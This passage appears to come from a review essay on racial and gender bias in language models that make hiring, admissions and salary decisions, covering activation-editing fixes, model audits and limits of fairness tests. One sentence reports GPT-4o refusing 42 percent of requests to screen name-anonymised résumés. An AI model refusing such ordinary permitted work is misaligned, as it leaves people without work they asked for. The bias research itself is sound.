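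They looked for a "race subspace", a set of directions that carries the effect of the applicant's name on the decision. For an applicant $t$ and another applicant $s$, they replaced $t$'s component in the subspace with $s$'s:

$$h' = P^{\perp}h(t) + P\,h(s).$$

$P$ projects onto the subspace, and $P^\perp$ projects onto the directions orthogonal to it. Training adjusted the subspace until this swap had the same effect on the decision as giving $t$ the name of $s$. To reduce bias, the researchers then replaced every applicant's component in the subspace with the average across applicants from all four groups.

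To compute their bias score, they take the standard deviation of the four decisions, coded as 0 or 1, on the same qualifications with names from the four groups. They average this over all profiles and multiply by 100, so the maximum is 50. The table shows the results for Gemma with subspaces learned from admissions prompts written as ordinary text.

| Test | Bias before | Bias after | Accepted before (%) | Accepted after (%) |
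|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, same format | 13.5 | 5.8 | 55.4 | 60.4 |
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | 65.6 | 69.8 |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 40.9 | 3.8 |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | 53.6 | 74.1 |

The edit transferred from admissions to hiring. With the bulleted list, bias fell only because the model rejected almost everyone. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the model's entire representation at that layer reduced bias about as much as editing only the race subspace. Transfer was even weaker in LLaMA.

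Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks had more success. Their models were four to fourteen times larger. They also changed one direction per attribute at every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan changed 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions at the last token of one layer. A subspace that large, trained to reproduce particular decisions, may include much that has nothing to do with race. No experiment has varied these factors separately on the same model, so it isn't clear which matter.

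### The 2026 audits

Gao and colleagues found that newer models mostly favour the groups that GPT-3.5-turbo disadvantaged. Positive gaps in the table favour White or male applicants.

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
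| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

They suggest that training to make models behave well first overcorrected the bias and later brought it closer to zero. But GPT-3.5-turbo is their only model from before 2024, so the evidence of a reversal depends heavily on it. Their prompts also had no company culture text or selective hiring requirement. GPT-5.4-mini's result is encouraging, but Karvonen and Marks' models also looked unbiased in simple tests.

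The preference for women also appears in Japanese. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and asked five models, in Japanese, to score the candidates from 1 to 10. Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, and the gap was significant in every model except Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models to disregard name and gender reduced the average gap only to 0.14.

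Removing the name eliminated the gap because it made the male and female versions identical. This works when the name is the only clue to gender, though GPT-4o refused 42 percent of requests in which a placeholder replaced the name. Real résumés contain other clues, and *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found demographic bias in 18 models that screened anonymised résumés containing subtle sociocultural markers.

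A model that favours women for interviews may still suggest lower pay for them. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found this pattern in older models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2. Women were 14 percent more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, but most of the models offered them less money. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. Every model's average estimate was higher for men, by 1 to 2.8 percent.

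Part of that difference came from wording, since the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones used "empathetic". When the wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. A salary estimate may also reflect what employers pay, so a gap can be an accurate prediction of an unfair market. Karvonen and Marks tested only interviews, and an edit that equalises interview rates might not equalise salary estimates.

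### Equal decisions from unequal representations

Two newer studies examined models whose decisions already looked fair. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) adapted Karvonen and Marks' hiring task for three models with two to nine billion weights. They derived an expertise direction from sentences in which users describe themselves as experts or beginners. Hiring rates didn't differ significantly by race or gender, but candidates' average positions along this direction did. Steering the models along this direction also changed their decisions. In the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, steering moved the hiring rate from 50 percent up to 75 or down to 25.

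It is less clear that the direction represents a candidate's competence. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often scored higher on it than accepted ones.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested language models on mortgage decisions, using 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Gemma-3-12B approved Black and White applicants at similar rates, but the average difference between the model's activations for the two groups grew through most of the network. Adding that difference to the activations at a sensitive layer reversed nearly all decisions in some conditions. The effect was much stronger in one direction than the other, and the asymmetry was reversed in Qwen2.5.

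The researchers multiplied the average difference by 5 to 40, so these interventions were far larger than anything a name produces. The reversals show that the model can respond to this direction, but they don't show that it does so for real applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann also made the model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer, but training can introduce behavior that the model didn't have before.

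A hidden difference harms applicants only if it affects decisions. It might do so under another prompt, as happened when Karvonen and Marks added company details. Neither study tested a way of removing the difference, so Karvonen and Marks' edit still lacks a comparable test on newer models.

### Objections to the tests and the standard

Karvonen and Marks considered only Black and White candidates, and men and women. Nguyen and Tan used four racial groups, and Keita and colleagues used six. With more than two groups, editing a single direction is generally not enough to make all the averages equal, and the midpoint between two groups may not be neutral for a third. Karvonen and Marks suggest editing a subspace instead, as Nguyen and Tan did.

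Their hiring task is also simpler than real hiring. Most prompts had no detailed job description, and the model judged one candidate at a time. The selection procedure can greatly affect how biased the results are. *Small Changes, Big Impact* compared choosing directly between candidates with scoring them separately and drawing up a shortlist. The average deviation from the fair result, which the researchers defined differently for each procedure, was 0.20 for direct comparison and 0.70 for shortlisting.

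Another weakness of the college experiment is that a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge this but point out that editing the model with a race direction derived from names reduced the gap. This is good evidence that the preference is related to race, but it isn't conclusive, because a direction that separates racial groups may also carry attributes correlated with race. For the same reason, the edit could remove information that an employer may legitimately use.

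Equal treatment under a name swap is a reasonable minimum, since an employer has no good reason to prefer one of two résumés that differ only in the name. It doesn't cover advantages that led to different résumés, such as access to a better school. Counterfactual fairness does cover them, but it requires a causal model of how race or gender affects schooling, employment and everything else on the page. People disagree about such models, and a résumé contains too little information to choose between them. The edit is meant only to stop the model from responding to signs of race and gender, so an applicant who had fewer opportunities is still judged on the résumé that resulted.
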